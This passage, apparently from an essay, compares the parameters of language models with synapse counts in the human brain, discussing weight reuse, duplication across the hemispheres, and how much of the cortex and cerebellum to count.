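Artificial networks can also reuse weights in ways that the brain cannot. A network that recognises images can apply one edge detector to every part of a picture. The visual cortex needs a separate set of synapses for each part of the visual field, because each synapse is fixed in place. This could explain much of the gap for vision. It should matter less for language, since words arrive one after another and the brain can process them all with the same synapses. A language model also uses the same weights at every position in a text, but this mainly saves time by letting it process thousands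 of words together.

Even so, the brain has some duplication of its own. Several of Wolna and colleagues' language areas have a counterpart in the other half of the cortex. If the two sides do some of the same work, an artificial network might need only one copy. The same may be true of Purkinje cells that share a climbing-fibre input.

The last difficulty is that a language model stores far more than language. If the brain's language network is as selective as Fedorenko and colleagues argue, other parts of the brain handle most of arithmetic, planning and remembering facts such as who won a war. A language model has no such clear division, and its parameters store chemistry and case law along with grammar. Comparing all its parameters with 4 trillion synapses therefore means comparing a whole model with a small part of a brain.

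One remedy would be to count only the parameters a model uses for language, but nobody can yet separate them cleanly. The alternative is to include more of the brain. If language, general knowledge and reasoning together take up a third of the cortex, they involve about 38 trillion synapses, and a third of the cerebellum would add between 1 and 8 trillion. The one-third share is only a guess, but the estimate depends much more on which abilities the model has to match than on whether the cerebellum is included. Adding knowledge and reasoning to language multiplies the cortical figure by nearly ten, while adding the cerebellum raises either figure by at most about a fifth.
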